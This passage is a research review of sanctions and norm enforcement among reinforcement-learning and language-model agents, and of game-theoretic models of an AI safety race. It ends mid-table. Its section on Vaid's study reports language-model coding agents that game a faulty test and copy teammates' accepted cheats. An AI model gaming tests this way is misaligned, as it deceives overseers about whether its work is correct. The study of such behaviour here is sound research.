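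Additional enforcement could easily have lowered the collective return, which counts fines here, because each correct punishment takes 20 points from it and each mistake takes 55. Köster and colleagues divided training into ten periods and compared the two versions that had rules, with 15 separately trained populations in each. In the third period, populations with the arbitrary norm earned more (t(28) = 3.94, p = 0.0005), by about 1.4 times the standard deviation between populations. The gap was about 1.2 standard deviations in the fourth period (t(28) = 3.26, p = 0.003). A smaller advantage after that (t(28) = 2.43, p = 0.022) is not significant after correcting for ten comparisons.

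By late training, these agents had lost their advantage in earnings, though they were still better at avoiding the poison. Enforcing a useless rule continually reduces earnings, and the agents may also have avoided poison partly by moving more slowly, which means eating less of everything.

The arbitrary norm had a more lasting effect on accuracy. In some populations with only the useful rule, agents that had learned to aim at offenders went back to hitting many unmarked agents, but this didn't happen in any population with both rules. Such relapses are common in deep reinforcement learning, and Köster and colleagues don't know why the arbitrary norm prevented them.

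### Practice at punishing

The mid-training gain most likely comes from practice at punishing. *Silly rules enhance learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents* (Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2021) points out that chasing and hitting a marked agent takes the same skill whatever the target ate. An agent that practises on violators of the arbitrary rule therefore gets better at enforcing the useful one. Compliance doesn't transfer in this way, because an agent has to learn to avoid each forbidden colour separately. But it learns to avoid each one faster when punishment is quick and reliable, since it then loses reward soon after eating.

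The researchers tested what individual agents had learned by copying them at various points in training, switching off the copies' learning, and putting each copy in a room containing only one berry or one marked agent. Agents trained with both rules learned sooner to attack the marked agent and to avoid the poisonous berry.

Among the 15 populations with only the useful rule, those that punished more early in training spent less time poisoned later (r = −0.79). Among populations with both rules, the correlation was weaker and could be due to chance (r = −0.5, p = 0.057). Both correlations fit the practice explanation, but a population that simply learns fast would also punish early and avoid poison later. Comparing populations with one rule to those with both gives better evidence, because the researchers decided which populations got the second rule.

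The benefit also varied when Köster and colleagues changed the number of players, the number of berry colours and the delay before the poison took effect. The arbitrary norm tended to help more in larger groups and when the poisonous berry was harder to identify, though not steadily (the gain was largest with eight players, not ten). Agents that can easily tell what harms them need enforcement less, and so gain less from practising it.

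All of these results depend on the 35 points that a punisher receives for hitting a marked target. Dasgupta and Musolesi's agents didn't learn to punish when doing so left them with a small net loss, and nothing in the berry game suggests that its agents would have. Köster and colleagues compare their arrangement to medieval Iceland, where an official called the lawspeaker declared the law, private individuals enforced it, and anyone could take an outlaw's property without repercussions. This is a precedent for rewarding punishers out of the offender's losses, but such rewards give them a reason to accuse the innocent. The game removes that danger because the marks are always accurate and agents can't mark their rivals.

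*Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents* (2022) concludes that apparently pointless rules can indirectly affect welfare by helping agents learn to enforce and comply with norms in general.

### Pointless rules as a test of enforcement

Some of the same researchers had earlier proposed a different benefit. *Legible Normativity for AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell, Andrus and Hadfield, 2018) argues that arbitrary norms let the members of a group find out whether enforcement works before they have to rely on it.

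Their example of such norms comes from the Awá, a hunter-gatherer people in Brazil. Awá men spend four or more hours a day making and repairing arrows. On nine foraging trips in one season they carried 402 arrows and used nine of them. They keep the arrows warm in smoke, which seems to serve no practical purpose, and they use only dark feathers. The one man who makes very long arrows with bright feathers is mocked and doesn't socialize with the rest of the village.

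In the model, 100 group members meet in random pairs, and in each meeting an outsider decides whether to break a rule at the expense of one of them. The outsider complies if the other member, the bystander, is a punisher. The potential victim gains 1 if the outsider complies with an important rule and loses 1 if not, but neither gains nor loses anything under an arbitrary norm. Membership is therefore worthwhile only if more than half of the members are punishers. Nobody knows the share of punishers, but members update their estimates after each meeting and can leave the group permanently at any time.

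A meeting over an arbitrary norm shows whether the bystander punishes, as a meeting over an important rule does, but without any risk to the victim. Suppose that after a scare, members estimate that 60% of bystanders punish, but hold that estimate only as firmly as if it rested on two observations. If the next bystander doesn't punish, the estimate drops to 40%, and leaving looks sensible. A member that has already watched nine harmless meetings is much less likely to leave because one bystander didn't punish.

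Hadfield-Menell and colleagues simulated 1,000 groups for each setting. When the true share of punishers was 60% and the scare was false, about 75% of the groups with nine arbitrary meetings for every important one survived to the end, with 50 members left on average. Groups with fewer arbitrary norms lost most of their members before stabilising, if they survived at all. When the true share had dropped to 40%, groups with many arbitrary norms collapsed faster. The researchers count this as an advantage too, because members lose by staying in a group with so few punishers.

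Arbitrary norms must take little from punishers, who lose a small amount of payoff in every meeting to signal that they will punish. If a punisher loses 0.02 per meeting and there are ten meetings for each important one, the loss is 0.2 per important meeting. That is as much as an average victim gains from an important rule when 60% of members punish. With losses this large, groups with many arbitrary norms collapsed quickly. When members were already confident about the share of punishers, arbitrary norms brought only losses.

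A minor duty with a public deadline could serve as this kind of test among AI developers. If a signatory of the White House accord missed the 31 December deadline for hiring an auditor and nobody reacted, the others would learn something about how the group would respond to a larger breach. They would learn less than members of the simulated groups do, because a punisher in the model enforces every rule, while a company might well complain about a rival's late paperwork and stay silent about a serious breach by its largest customer.

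### Learning the rule from other agents' sanctions

*A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions* (Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues, 2021) presents the Classifier Norm Model, which gives agents a built-in motivation to enforce a rule without specifying what the rule is.

1. Whenever an agent has another within range of its beam, the system records what the first agent saw and whether it fired. Firing counts as disapproval, and holding fire counts as approval.
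2. Every agent receives all of these records, including those of encounters it never saw.
3. Each agent uses them to train its own classifier, a neural network that looks at a single image and estimates how likely the group is to disapprove.
4. An agent that fires gets a bonus if its classifier put the chance of disapproval at 50% or more, and otherwise a penalty twice as large. An agent that holds fire gets neither.
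5. After a fixed number of steps the classifier stops learning, while the agent goes on adjusting its behaviour.

Unlike the envious agents of Hughes and colleagues, which had to know one another's rewards, these agents need only a public record of who sanctioned whom and in what situation. This is closer to the position of companies, which keep their objectives and internal results private but often complain about each other in public.

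Vinitsky and colleagues tested the design in two games. In both, a first hit freezes the target for 25 steps and marks it. A target hit again while marked loses 10 points and is removed for another 25 steps.

One game is a version of Cleanup with two kinds of pollution. Apples grow well only if agents concentrate on cleaning one kind, and cleaning both equally achieves nothing. In the other game, Allelopathic Harvest, 16 agents can replant berry patches in red, green or blue. The more of the field a colour covers, the faster each patch of that colour grows, so a field of one colour yields three times as many berries as an even mixture of all three. But planting takes time away from eating, and the agents prefer different colours. Half get 2 points from a red berry and 1 from any other, while the other half have the same preference for green.

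Agents in both games turn the colour of whatever they last planted or cleaned, and they tend to turn grey if they only eat, so free riders are usually easy to see. But the classifier has to learn from the group's behaviour whether being grey is an offence.

The classifier agents earned more than ordinary learners in both games, over 20 runs of the berry game and 10 of Cleanup. These earnings include losses from hits but exclude the artificial bonuses. In the berry game, the most common colour covered more than half of the field on average. The classifier agents made about as many hits as ordinary learners in the berry game and more in Cleanup, so the improvement must have come from a change in whom they hit.

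The colour the agents settled on depended partly on luck. Early in training, agents fire more or less at random, and any accidental pattern becomes data for every classifier. The bonus then rewards agents for repeating the pattern, which produces more data of the same kind. In several runs, this process left the group with a field full of blue berries.

If the agents share all the berries equally, a blue field is worth 3 points for every berry an even mixture of colors would have produced, and a red or green field is worth 4.5. The mixture is worth at most about 1.7. The blue norm is thus much better than no norm, but a third worse than a red or green one. Changing from blue to red would double the value of a berry for half of the agents and leave the other half no worse off once the field had changed. But the others are likely to punish an agent that starts planting red on its own. Boyd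 and Richerson's theorem allows for outcomes like this, and here agents reached one by learning from one another.

The early pattern may begin as competition rather than disapproval. Agents also fire to win a contested berry, as the selfish agents of Perolat and colleagues did, and the records don't show why an agent fired. A classifier could therefore learn a norm from shots that were originally competitive.

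Vinitsky and colleagues then tested variations of the design, running Cleanup ten times for each. When the classifier never stopped learning, the group's earnings rose sharply and then quickly fell. One possible cause is that agents sometimes hit cooperators by accident, and when most agents cooperate, the classifier learns from those accidents that cooperation is an offence. Another is that the classifier forgets how to classify an offence that no longer occurs, which lets the offence return. Stopping the classifier's learning avoids both problems, but it also fixes the group's idea of an offence early in training, so a group that has settled on blue can't learn a better rule.

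Agents that learned only from sanctions they saw did better than ordinary learners but worse than agents with the full public record. Cutting the bonus and the penalty to 0.9 each, less than the value of one apple, reduced earnings slightly.

Rewarding agents for conforming can also lead to excessive punishment, as it did in the Coin Game, where both agents came to punish every action. With only two agents, the group's opinion is little more than the partner's habits. If both punish often early in training, both classifiers learn that punishing is normal, and both agents then receive a bonus for doing more of it. Tang and colleagues call the method they used there CNM, but they cite a different model of sanctions for it, so their version may not match the original.

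### Punishing whatever does harm

Tang and colleagues' own method, Adaptive Punishment for Cooperation, identifies defection without using the group's opinion. Each agent first trains a network to choose another agent's actions to minimize its owner's reward, with some pressure to keep the choices varied. An action counts as defection if the network chooses it more often than a random choice would.

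The fine depends on how strongly the network favours the action. In a public-goods game with partial contributions, players that gave nothing paid the full fine, those that gave a little paid 79% or 70% of it, and full contributors paid no fine.

An agent also punishes less when punishment isn't working. It divides the game into periods and counts the other agent's defections in each. A period fails if defections are still common and haven't fallen. The chance of punishing the next defection is 1 minus the share of failed periods, so after six failed periods out of ten, the chance is 40%. Against a player programmed to always defect, the agent punishes often at first and then less.

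Tang and colleagues tested the method in four games with two to 12 agents. The scores below are group totals that exclude fines and the cost of imposing them.

| | Coin Game | Clearing snow | Hunting stags | Foraging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 24.6 | 119.6 | 19.0 | 439.3 |
| Untrained network judges defection | 0.0 | 31.8 | 0.0 | 60.6 |
| Agents always punish defection | 24.6 | 119.5 | 19.0 | 438.8 |

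Recognising defection accounts for nearly all of the method's success. Holding back when punishment fails made almost no difference when all agents used the method, because defection soon became rare. It avoids wasted punishment only against opponents that don't respond. But a target that understood this could keep defecting until the punisher gave up. The tests didn't include an opponent that did this on purpose.

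The agents also don't choose whether to punish. The formula sets the fine and deducts its cost automatically, so second-order free riding is impossible. In a five-player public-goods game, Tang and colleagues derive the same threshold as in the earlier worked example, a fine of more than 0.1 from each of four punishers. In training, fines of 0.3 produced full cooperation even when each fine cost the punisher 1.4, a fine-to-cost ratio of about 0.2. At that ratio, a player that could stop punishing would have a strong incentive to do so.

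The definition of defection is the harder part to apply outside a game. In these four games, an action that hurts another agent usually hurts the group too. Among companies, a developer may lose more profit to a rival's better product than to its unsafe one, so a developer that punished whatever reduced its own profits would suppress competition.

### Quotas, roles and a regulator

A written quota avoids this problem because it defines exactly what counts as an offence. In *A Regulation Enforcement Solution for Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, Sun, Chang and colleagues (2019) limited each of five agents to three apples at a time. Four always complied, while the fifth took up to five. A simple program identified the offender without error, and the others responded with a boycott. In training, each compliant agent's reward fell by the offender's observed harvest multiplied by a number that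 set the strength of the boycott. This penalty resembles the envy of Hughes and colleagues' agents, but only a rule-breaker's harvest triggers it. The agents had no beam, so they could hurt the offender only by getting to apples first.

| Strength of boycott | Offender's harvest | Average compliant agent's harvest |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,063 | 976 |
| 0.5 | 1,014 | 964 |
| 1 | 892 | 950 |
| 1.5 | 872 | 949 |
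| 2 | 818 | 910 |

If all five had complied, each would have collected about 985 apples, so the boycott deters the offender at a strength of 1 but not at 0.5. At a strength of 1, the offender loses about 172 apples, which is 1.6 times the roughly 106 that the four others lose between them. The equivalent ratio for the fining beam is much higher, at 50, but the boycott still deters because four agents share the loss.

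The boycott gets weaker as the number of offenders grows. In a second experiment, Sun and colleagues used ten agents, eight of which always complied, and measured what the other two earned under a boycott of strength 2. A lone offender collected 481 apples, compared with 728 if both complied. Two offenders collected 678 each, and if just one of them had returned to the quota, it would have gained only about 5 apples. With a third offender, breaking the rule might well have again earned more than complying.

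The experiment shows how to enforce a quota, but it would have come out much the same if the quota had been pointless. Without the boycott, the two agents collected 844 apples each if both broke the rule and 728 each if both kept it. Sun and colleagues justify the limit as long-term protection for the resource, but in their game a new tree appears whenever one dies.

A group could avoid bad rules by testing many and keeping those that work. Yaman, Leibo and colleagues (2022), in *The emergence of division of labor through decentralized social sanctioning*, tested this approach with agents that choose roles on a grid and sanction their neighbours. In one game, herders can graze a pasture considerately or greedily, or work without reward to make the grass grow faster. The rules are a table of how much an agent in each role gives to, or takes from, a neighbour in each other role. The program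 makes small random changes to the table and keeps those that raise the group's average payoff.

Groups with these sanctions came closer than any other learners to the best arrangement that a central search could find. Selfish learners did worst, because they all overgrazed and destroyed the pasture. In some versions of the game, working had no effect on the grass, yet the sanctions still moved more agents into that role. Agents that work don't graze, so this reduced the number of herders. Having fewer harvesters was part of the solution, as it was in the orchard of Perolat and colleagues.

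Enforcement is much easier in Yaman and colleagues' simulation than it would be among companies. Agents apply the table automatically, and a punisher keeps whatever it takes from its neighbour, so sanctions destroy nothing. The search also lets a group try one set of rules after another and discard those that fail, which prevents an outcome like the field of blue berries. AI developers would have to choose their rules with very few trials.

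Another option is to take enforcement away from the players. In *Exploring the effects of punishment severity and norm update frequency* (Cheang, José and Sichman), a central regulator learns how much to let each of five players take from a shared resource and how heavily to fine those that take more. Together the players can take 7,500 units per round, twice the most that can grow back. The regulator's reward is the group's total consumption, so it does best by keeping the resource productive.

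Over ten runs of each version, groups tended to do better when the regulator could change the rules more often. With long gaps between changes, the resource could collapse before the regulator reacted. The version with the most frequent changes reached the highest consumption, but consumption later fell by about a third, perhaps because training became unstable. Groups also tended to do better with heavier fines, but not noticeably better when the regulator could adjust the fines than when they were fixed in advance. No player has to give up any reward to punish another in this game, but Cheang and colleagues assume a regulator that sees the state of the resource, can fine anyone and acts only for the good of the group.

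## Language-model agents that can sanction one another

A reinforcement learner discovers what a fining beam does by firing it thousands of times, whereas a language-model agent reads the rules in a text prompt. The prompt also lists the agent's options and what has happened so far, and the agent replies with a move. The agent's network doesn't change during the game, so each prompt has to include anything it needs to remember from earlier rounds.

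A language-model agent does, however, have habits from its training. Its training text includes much about free riders, fines and fair shares, and developers usually train it further to be helpful and agreeable. It can therefore fine a free rider in the first round, without the trial and error that defeated the selfish learners of Tang and colleagues. It may do so because it has worked out that punishment will raise contributions, or because it is repeating what people do in texts about such games. Its behavior can also depend on how the prompt is worded. *Exploring Causal Mechanisms with Generative Agent-Based Models* (2026) points out that an experiment with one prompt sentence measures the effect of that sentence on that model, however often researchers repeat it. The paper proposes averaging over many paraphrases and several models.

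### A fishery with hidden payoffs

Language models may do well in standard commons games partly because they recall the solution from training. Gupta, Zhong and colleagues therefore built a simulated fishery for *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation*, in which agents never see the payoff formula and have to infer it from results. Each round has four steps.

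1. Each agent chooses how much effort to put into fishing. Its catch is proportional to its effort and to the stock of fish, and it eats a fixed amount.
2. It sees what a few randomly chosen agents did, and can punish one of them at a cost to itself.
3. It sees how others have fared and can imitate those who did better.
4. It proposes a norm in plain language, and the group votes. The winning text goes into everyone's next prompt.

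The fish grow back fastest when the stock is at half its maximum. At that level, a group can take 5% of the maximum every round in the "harsh" lake and 15% in the "rich" one. A run ended when the stock collapsed, when the first agent starved, or after 50 rounds.

In the harsh lake, groups of Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4o lasted longer when their prompts gave them altruistic starting beliefs. Smaller models fished out the stock early whatever their starting beliefs. In the rich lake, DeepSeek-R1 often reached round 50 and lasted significantly longer than every other model. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o typically lasted about 30 rounds and had cautious norms. Some altruistic groups of smaller models starved because they fished too little. These models are all now well behind the best ones, so their ranking is of limited interest.

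Gupta and colleagues switched punishment off only in a version with simple programmed agents, which punish others for catching more than the group's norm. When punishment stopped at round 15, cooperation declined quickly and the stock ran out sooner. Punishment can therefore protect this fishery when agents follow a fixed rule for applying it, but the test didn't measure whether punishment by the language models helped.

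In the language-model experiments, the researchers removed imitation, voting, or both, and left punishment in place. Groups that could vote but not imitate lasted 27 rounds on average, compared with 18 for groups that could imitate but not vote, and 16 for groups that could do neither. The power to punish evidently wasn't enough to keep groups going when their agents had no shared idea of what counted as overfishing. Ostrom's players also got much of their gain from agreeing on what to do.

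Survival time is an awkward measure of how well punishment works here. A fine reduces the target's wealth, and an agent whose wealth falls below zero starves, which ends the run. A group that punished harshly could therefore have a short survival time even with plenty of fish left in the lake.

### Whom the models fine

Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, tested language models on the public-goods game that Herrmann and colleagues ran in 16 cities. The models were six sizes of Qwen 2.5, an older family of open models, with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). Punishment slightly lowered final-round contributions at every model size, whereas by Teo's benchmark it raises people's contributions by about 12 tokens out of 20.

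| Parameters (billions) | Final contribution, no punishment | Final contribution, with punishment | Extra punishment per token contributed | Retaliation correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 9.8 | 9.5 | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| 1.5 | 13.0 | 10.8 | 0.62 | 0.02 |
| 3 | 11.5 | 9.1 | −0.01 | −0.03 |
| 7 | 15.6 | 13.6 | 0.54 | −0.13 |
| 14 | 12.5 | 10.3 | 0.41 | 0.12 |
| 32 | 8.0 | 7.5 | −0.25 | 0.04 |

Three of the six model sizes fined high contributors more than low ones. The largest model fined low contributors more, as people in Boston or Nottingham would, but its contributions didn't rise either. The pattern changed direction between sizes and varied substantially between wordings, so Teo treats it as an observation that needs replication.

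The last column compares the punishment an agent received in one round with the punishment it dealt in the next. Teo takes the values near zero as a sign that the models don't retaliate, and adds that some models fined high contributors in the first round, before any agent had a reason to retaliate. The models with 1.5 and 14 billion parameters did so, but the 7-billion-parameter model fined low contributors in that round.

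I think the evidence on retaliation is weak for another reason. The prompts list past contributions and earnings but not fines, and the question about whom to punish shows only the current round. An agent that isn't told about a fine can hardly retaliate or be deterred by it, which may also explain why contributions didn't rise.

Teo also gave the same sanction four different names. In the final round, agents with 14 billion parameters contributed 5.9 tokens when the prompt used the word "points" and 10.7 when it used "punishment". That gap is more than twice the 2.2-token difference between having the sanction and not having it. The table uses the "deduction" wording. With "fee", the 7-billion-parameter model would have shown a small gain from punishment, 16.0 tokens against 15.6 without it. In these models, the effect of being able to punish is too small to separate from the effect of the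 sanction's name.

A broader test had the opposite result. In *Bias Cascade*, Zheng, Yao and colleagues (2026) rebuilt 30 classic social-science experiments with eight language models and checked whether each change to a game shifted the group's behavior in the same direction as it had shifted people's. Each comparison covers 40 runs, five per model.

| Change to the game | Same direction as people | No effect | Opposite direction |
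|---|---|---|---|
| Agents can punish | 90% | 10% | 0% |
| Agents sharing a resource can talk | 80% | 5% | 15% |
| Agents can reward contributors | 73% | 3% | 25% |
| Agents can gossip and temporarily exclude | 68% | 3% | 30% |
| Agents can choose their group | 45% | 3% | 53% |
| Each agent's harvest is visible | 43% | 23% | 35% |
| Agents can stay out of the project | 10% | 0% | 90% |

Punishment raised the contribution rate by about 7 percentage points in the first round and 35 in the fifth and last. Agents contributed more after being fined. This difference from Teo may be enough to explain the conflicting results, although a single older model family may also be a poor guide to language models in general. I would put more weight on the eight-model result, at least as evidence that punishment can work among such agents.

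Showing agents who overharvested did little by itself. With or without that information, eight agents cut a shared resource from 80 units to about 27 in the first round, before any agent could identify the worst offender. The second round left only 4 to 5% of the stock, and in more than 80% of the runs the agents eventually emptied it.

### Rewards, free riding and talk

Models that respond to fines may still choose not to impose them. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) adapted an experiment in which Gürerk and colleagues let people choose between a group with sanctions and a group without. In each of 15 rounds, seven copies of one model made that choice, and each contributed up to 20 tokens to its group's pot, which was multiplied by 1.6. Members of the group with sanctions could each spend up to 20 more tokens on rewarding or fining one another, and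 each token bought a reward of 1 or a fine of 3.

Agents running Llama 3.3 70B behaved much like people in how much they contributed (18.7 tokens on average) and how often they chose the group with sanctions (more than 99% of the time). But people had imposed 1.66 punishments for every reward, while the Llama agents imposed 0.06 and GPT-4o agents imposed none.

Preferring rewards makes economic sense in this game because a reward moves one token from one agent to another, while a fine destroys four. GPT-4o agents contributed five tokens fewer than Llama agents but earned slightly more, 48.1 per round against 46.8. If Llama agents had contributed as much as they did but never fined anyone, they would have earned about 51, so even rare fines cost them more than they gained from their higher contributions. Dreber and colleagues similarly found that the people who earned the most tended to punish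 least.

Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, cooperated less. OpenAI's o1-mini contributed 5.4 tokens on average, joined the group with sanctions only 28% of the time, and gave 5 tokens or fewer in 69% of its decisions. In its written reasoning, it often treated free riding as the rational choice. Another reasoning model, o3-mini on its medium setting, always joined the group with sanctions but contributed only 11 tokens. Two of the five reasoning set-ups were each run once.

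These results describe models from 2024 and early 2025, and newer work repeats only parts of the experiment. The original centered on letting agents choose their group, but in the runs by Zheng and colleagues this choice hurt slightly more often than it helped. *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (2026) tested three later reasoning models, Claude 4.6 Sonnet, Gemini 3 and GPT 5.2. Their cooperation averaged 91.2 with generous partners and 17.7 with extortionate ones, a sharper distinction than non-reasoning models made. So reasoning models don't free-ride on everyone, and they withhold cooperation from those who exploit them. Withholding cooperation is a kind of sanction, but these results don't show whether the models would pay to fine a free rider.

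Alsobay and colleagues report that communication helped people use punishment well, but it didn't reliably do so for language models. In *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents*, Madmoun and Lahlou (2025) let groups of four older models send one-word messages in a ten-round public-goods game with punishment. Contributions rose from 48% to 71%, but average payoffs fell from 184 to 128 tokens because other agents exploited and punished those that signalled cooperation.

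When the researchers raised the multiplier on the pot from 1.6 to 4, messages brought contributions to 100% and payoffs also rose. But with four players, a multiplier of 4 returns each contributed token to its owner in full, so players lose nothing by contributing. The messages therefore solved a coordination problem, and there was no free riding for punishment to prevent.

Some punishment looked mechanical. In one run, an agent fined a player who had given 10 tokens when others had given 12 to 15, citing a lesson from an earlier game about punishing promptly. Another model had written that lesson, and the researchers had pasted it into the prompt. A few sentences of bad advice can apparently outweigh what agents observe during a game. Groups that received lessons like this one after a series of games in which defecting pays earned 154 tokens, while groups that played the same series with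 bland advice earned 251.

### Penalties that agents vote for

Language models that write their own rules seem unlikely to give one another the job of punishing. In *Internal vs. External* (Niranjani, Kumar and Tan, 2026), six agents, all running GPT-OSS-120B, proposed and voted on rules every ten turns. In 30 runs across three games, no agent proposed that members should pay to punish offenders. The agents' proposals did include a 5% penalty for contributing too little, but they didn't specify who would impose it.

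By contrast, an automated search that generated and tested rule sets from outside the group settled on punishment. Its rules for the public-goods game told agents to contribute all 10 tokens and to spend one token punishing anyone who didn't. On a score that combines productivity, survival and harm, groups with these rules reached 0.47, compared with 0.38 for groups that wrote their own rules and 0.34 for groups with none. The game made fining more attractive than usual, because an overseer removed the poorest player every ten rounds and each token spent on a fine took three from the player punished.

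The researchers then changed the game so that each token in the pot shrank to three-quarters of a token. Contributing now destroyed value, but agents in groups with imposed rules still had to contribute and were punished if they refused. These groups went from best to worst, scoring 0.48 against 0.54 for groups that wrote their own rules. Boyd and Richerson's point that punishment can sustain any rule applies even to a rule that was good when it was written.

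In Rehm (2026), *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, five agents sharing a fishery could write laws as short programs, including catch limits, fines and exile. A checker tested each law and showed its effects, and laws that won a majority vote then ran automatically in every later round. When fish were abundant, the share of groups that survived without anyone starving rose from 52.5% to 75%, though the gain wasn't statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

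In the harshest version, the lake could feed only four of the five agents. Exile there mostly served to leave fewer agents to feed, and the target needn't have broken any rule. The votes are still evidence about sanctions. Across all versions, 17% of proposals were laws whose preview named the agent to be removed. Only 1.6% of these passed, compared with 35% of catch limits.

Rehm then held one exile law fixed and varied when it would take effect. The law won 8% of votes when the preview named an immediate victim, and 55% when the removal would come only in a later crisis. Showing voters the full program didn't close the gap. Agents were much more willing to approve a conditional threat than to act against a particular member. If companies behave similarly, an accord that fixes its penalties in advance has a better chance than one that leaves members to vote on punishing a named rival.

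The percentages may not mean much outside these prompts, because a single sentence of framing moved agents' approval of their own removal from 2.5% to 91%. Qwen 3.5 122B also showed self-interest. It voted for its own exile bills 85% of the time when they turned out to remove another agent, and 3% of the time when they removed Qwen itself.

### Rejecting a cheat

Language models outside laboratory games mostly sanction one another with words. On Moltbook, a social network whose members are all AI agents, posts with risky instructions were more likely than others to draw replies that enforced a norm, according to *OpenClaw Agents on Moltbook* (2026). *MoltNet* (2026) examined communities that had discussed an unwelcome kind of automated post, and found that agents complained in 21 of the 30 that had received such posts and in 30 of the 60 that hadn't. Complaining required almost nothing of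 these agents and imposed no material penalty on the offender.

In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents to test how well mild sanctions of this sort deter onlookers. Each agent got a programming problem in which one test was wrong, so every correct solution failed it. The instructions forbade writing code to fit the test and required agents to report a task they couldn't complete. An agent counted as cheating if its code returned the wrong answer the test expected. Agents in teams could read a record of their teammates' code, with each entry marked accepted or rejected.

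Most of the experiments used GPT-5.6-luna. Working alone, 7% of agents cheated. Among those who saw that a teammate's cheat had been accepted, 94% did. Rejection reduced this much less than one might expect:

- Most agents copied a cheat even when the record marked it as rejected.
- When an added line said that an audit had reversed the acceptance and that the teammate had been penalized, copying fell only from 96% to 68%.
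- An AI reviewer that read the code approved just one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents who then saw the cheat in the record (34%) went on to cheat.

Rejection is a weak sanction partly because it takes nothing from the cheater. The reviewer detected almost every cheat, but detection alone deters little. Even the line about a penalty specified no amount, and the agents reading it had no tokens or reward to lose.

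A rejected cheat also stays in the record as working code. Each honest agent has just watched its own correct solution fail, and it can see in the record one that passes. Rejecting a cheat therefore draws attention to it. Vaid suggests testing whether deleting rejected cheats from the record helps.

Automatic labels also reject honest work. A correct solution that fails the faulty test gets the same mark as a detected cheat, so onlookers can't tell from the mark which to avoid. Similarly, if punishers in a group fine contributors and defectors alike, the fines add no incentive to contribute.

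Something similar could happen among AI developers. Suppose an auditor publishes how one company passed a safety test without making its system safer, and the company loses nothing. Its rivals then learn how to pass the test the same way, and that the company did so without consequences.

Warnings worked better than rejection because they told agents what was wrong. When an honest teammate named the faulty test and the rule in a chat message, cheats fell from 54 in 84 to 18 in 84. In another experiment, 61 of 80 agents cheated with no warning, 12 with one warning and 2 with two. But the warning had to come early. After a warning, 20% of agents cheated if the record left a teammate's cheat unmarked, compared with 82% if it showed the cheat as accepted.

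The choice of model mattered more than any of these measures. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied an accepted cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases without needing to be sanctioned.

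## Mathematical models of an AI race with sanctions

Since 2019, The Anh Han of Teesside University and a changing group of co-authors have modelled AI developers, whereas the agents described so far shared orchards, fisheries and pots of tokens. Their models are simple enough to work through by hand, so it is fairly easy to see which assumptions produce which results.

### Safe and unsafe developers

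*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) presents the original model, in which two developers compete over many rounds. In each round, a developer either follows safety precautions or ignores them. Precautions cost *c*, and a developer who follows them moves at speed 1, while one who ignores them moves at a higher speed *s*. Each round, the developers split market earnings of *b* in proportion to their speeds.

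If *b* = 4, *c* = 1 and *s* = 1.5, two safe developers get 2 each and pay 1 for precautions, which leaves each with 1. If only one is unsafe, it gets 1.5/2.5 of the market, worth 2.4, while its safe rival gets 1.6 and keeps 0.6. Two unsafe developers keep 2 each. A developer therefore earns 1.4 more by ignoring safety, whatever its rival does. But two unsafe developers also earn more than two safe ones, so these payoffs alone don't create a social dilemma.

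The dilemma comes from the prize and the risk of disaster. The first developer to complete *W* steps wins a prize *B*, which the two share if they tie. A developer that always ignores safety has a probability *p* of losing everything in a disaster. With *B* = 10,000 and *W* = 100, two safe developers each average 50 per round from the prize and 1 from the market. An unsafe developer with a safe rival finishes in about 67 rounds and takes the whole prize. If no disaster strikes, it averages 152.4 per round and its rival 0.6, while two unsafe developers average 77 each.

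| Disaster risk *p* | Both safe | Both unsafe | Unsafe developer with a safe rival | Zone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 51 | 61.6 | 121.9 | Innovation |
| 0.6 | 51 | 30.8 | 61.0 | Dilemma |
| 0.7 | 51 | 23.1 | 45.7 | Dilemma |
| 0.9 | 51 | 7.7 | 15.2 | Compliance |

Safety is better for both developers when *p* exceeds 1 − 1/*s*, or about 0.33. To find out what developers end up choosing, the model simulates 100 of them, who meet in pairs and tend to copy whoever earns more. The type that usually takes over is the one that earns more against an opponent equally likely to be safe or unsafe. Safe developers earn more against such an opponent when *p* exceeds 1 − 1/(3*s*), or about 0.78. Han and colleagues call the range between the two thresholds the dilemma zone, where safety is best for both developers but unsafe development spreads. In the innovation zone, below 0.33, speed is better for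 the developers, and they choose it.

A developer's incentives change partway through the zone. At a risk of 0.6, it does better by ignoring safety whether or not its rival is safe, so both greed and fear are present. At 0.7, it does better by matching a safe rival (a payoff of 51 against 45.7) but still does worse by being safe if its rival is not. From about 0.67 upwards, only fear remains, and a sanction mainly has to prevent the first breach.

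A developer that copies its rival's last move still loses to an unsafe rival. The unsafe developer gains half a step in the first round, keeps that lead when the other developer becomes unsafe too, and wins the entire prize.

Detection also does little if the offender loses only that round's income, since losing 2.4 does not deter a developer averaging 152. Detection matters more in a very long race. If the race takes a million steps, the prize adds only about a hundredth of a point per round, and the dilemma can even reverse. With no detection, developers that start safe and then copy their rival beat unsafe ones once the risk exceeds 0.25, although at risks below 0.5 they would all earn more by going fast. The work on sanctions concentrates on the short race, where the prize dominates.

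More competitors make the short race worse. With five developers, the upper threshold rises from 0.78 to 0.94, because one unsafe developer is enough to beat all the safe ones to the prize. The lower threshold stays at 0.33. Similarly, *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) credits a different model, by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, with showing that dividing a fixed pool of industry resources among more developers shifts those resources toward speed.

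### Slowing a rival down

*Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) added developers that punish. A punisher always plays safe. Once its rival has played unsafe, the punisher slows the rival by a fixed amount and loses some speed itself. Reporting misconduct to the authorities or the press, or refusing to collaborate, might have this effect.

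The result depends on who wins the race after the slowdown. The table applies the model's formulas to the same payoffs as before.

| Punisher's loss of speed | Target's loss of speed | Winner | Punishers prevail when the risk exceeds |
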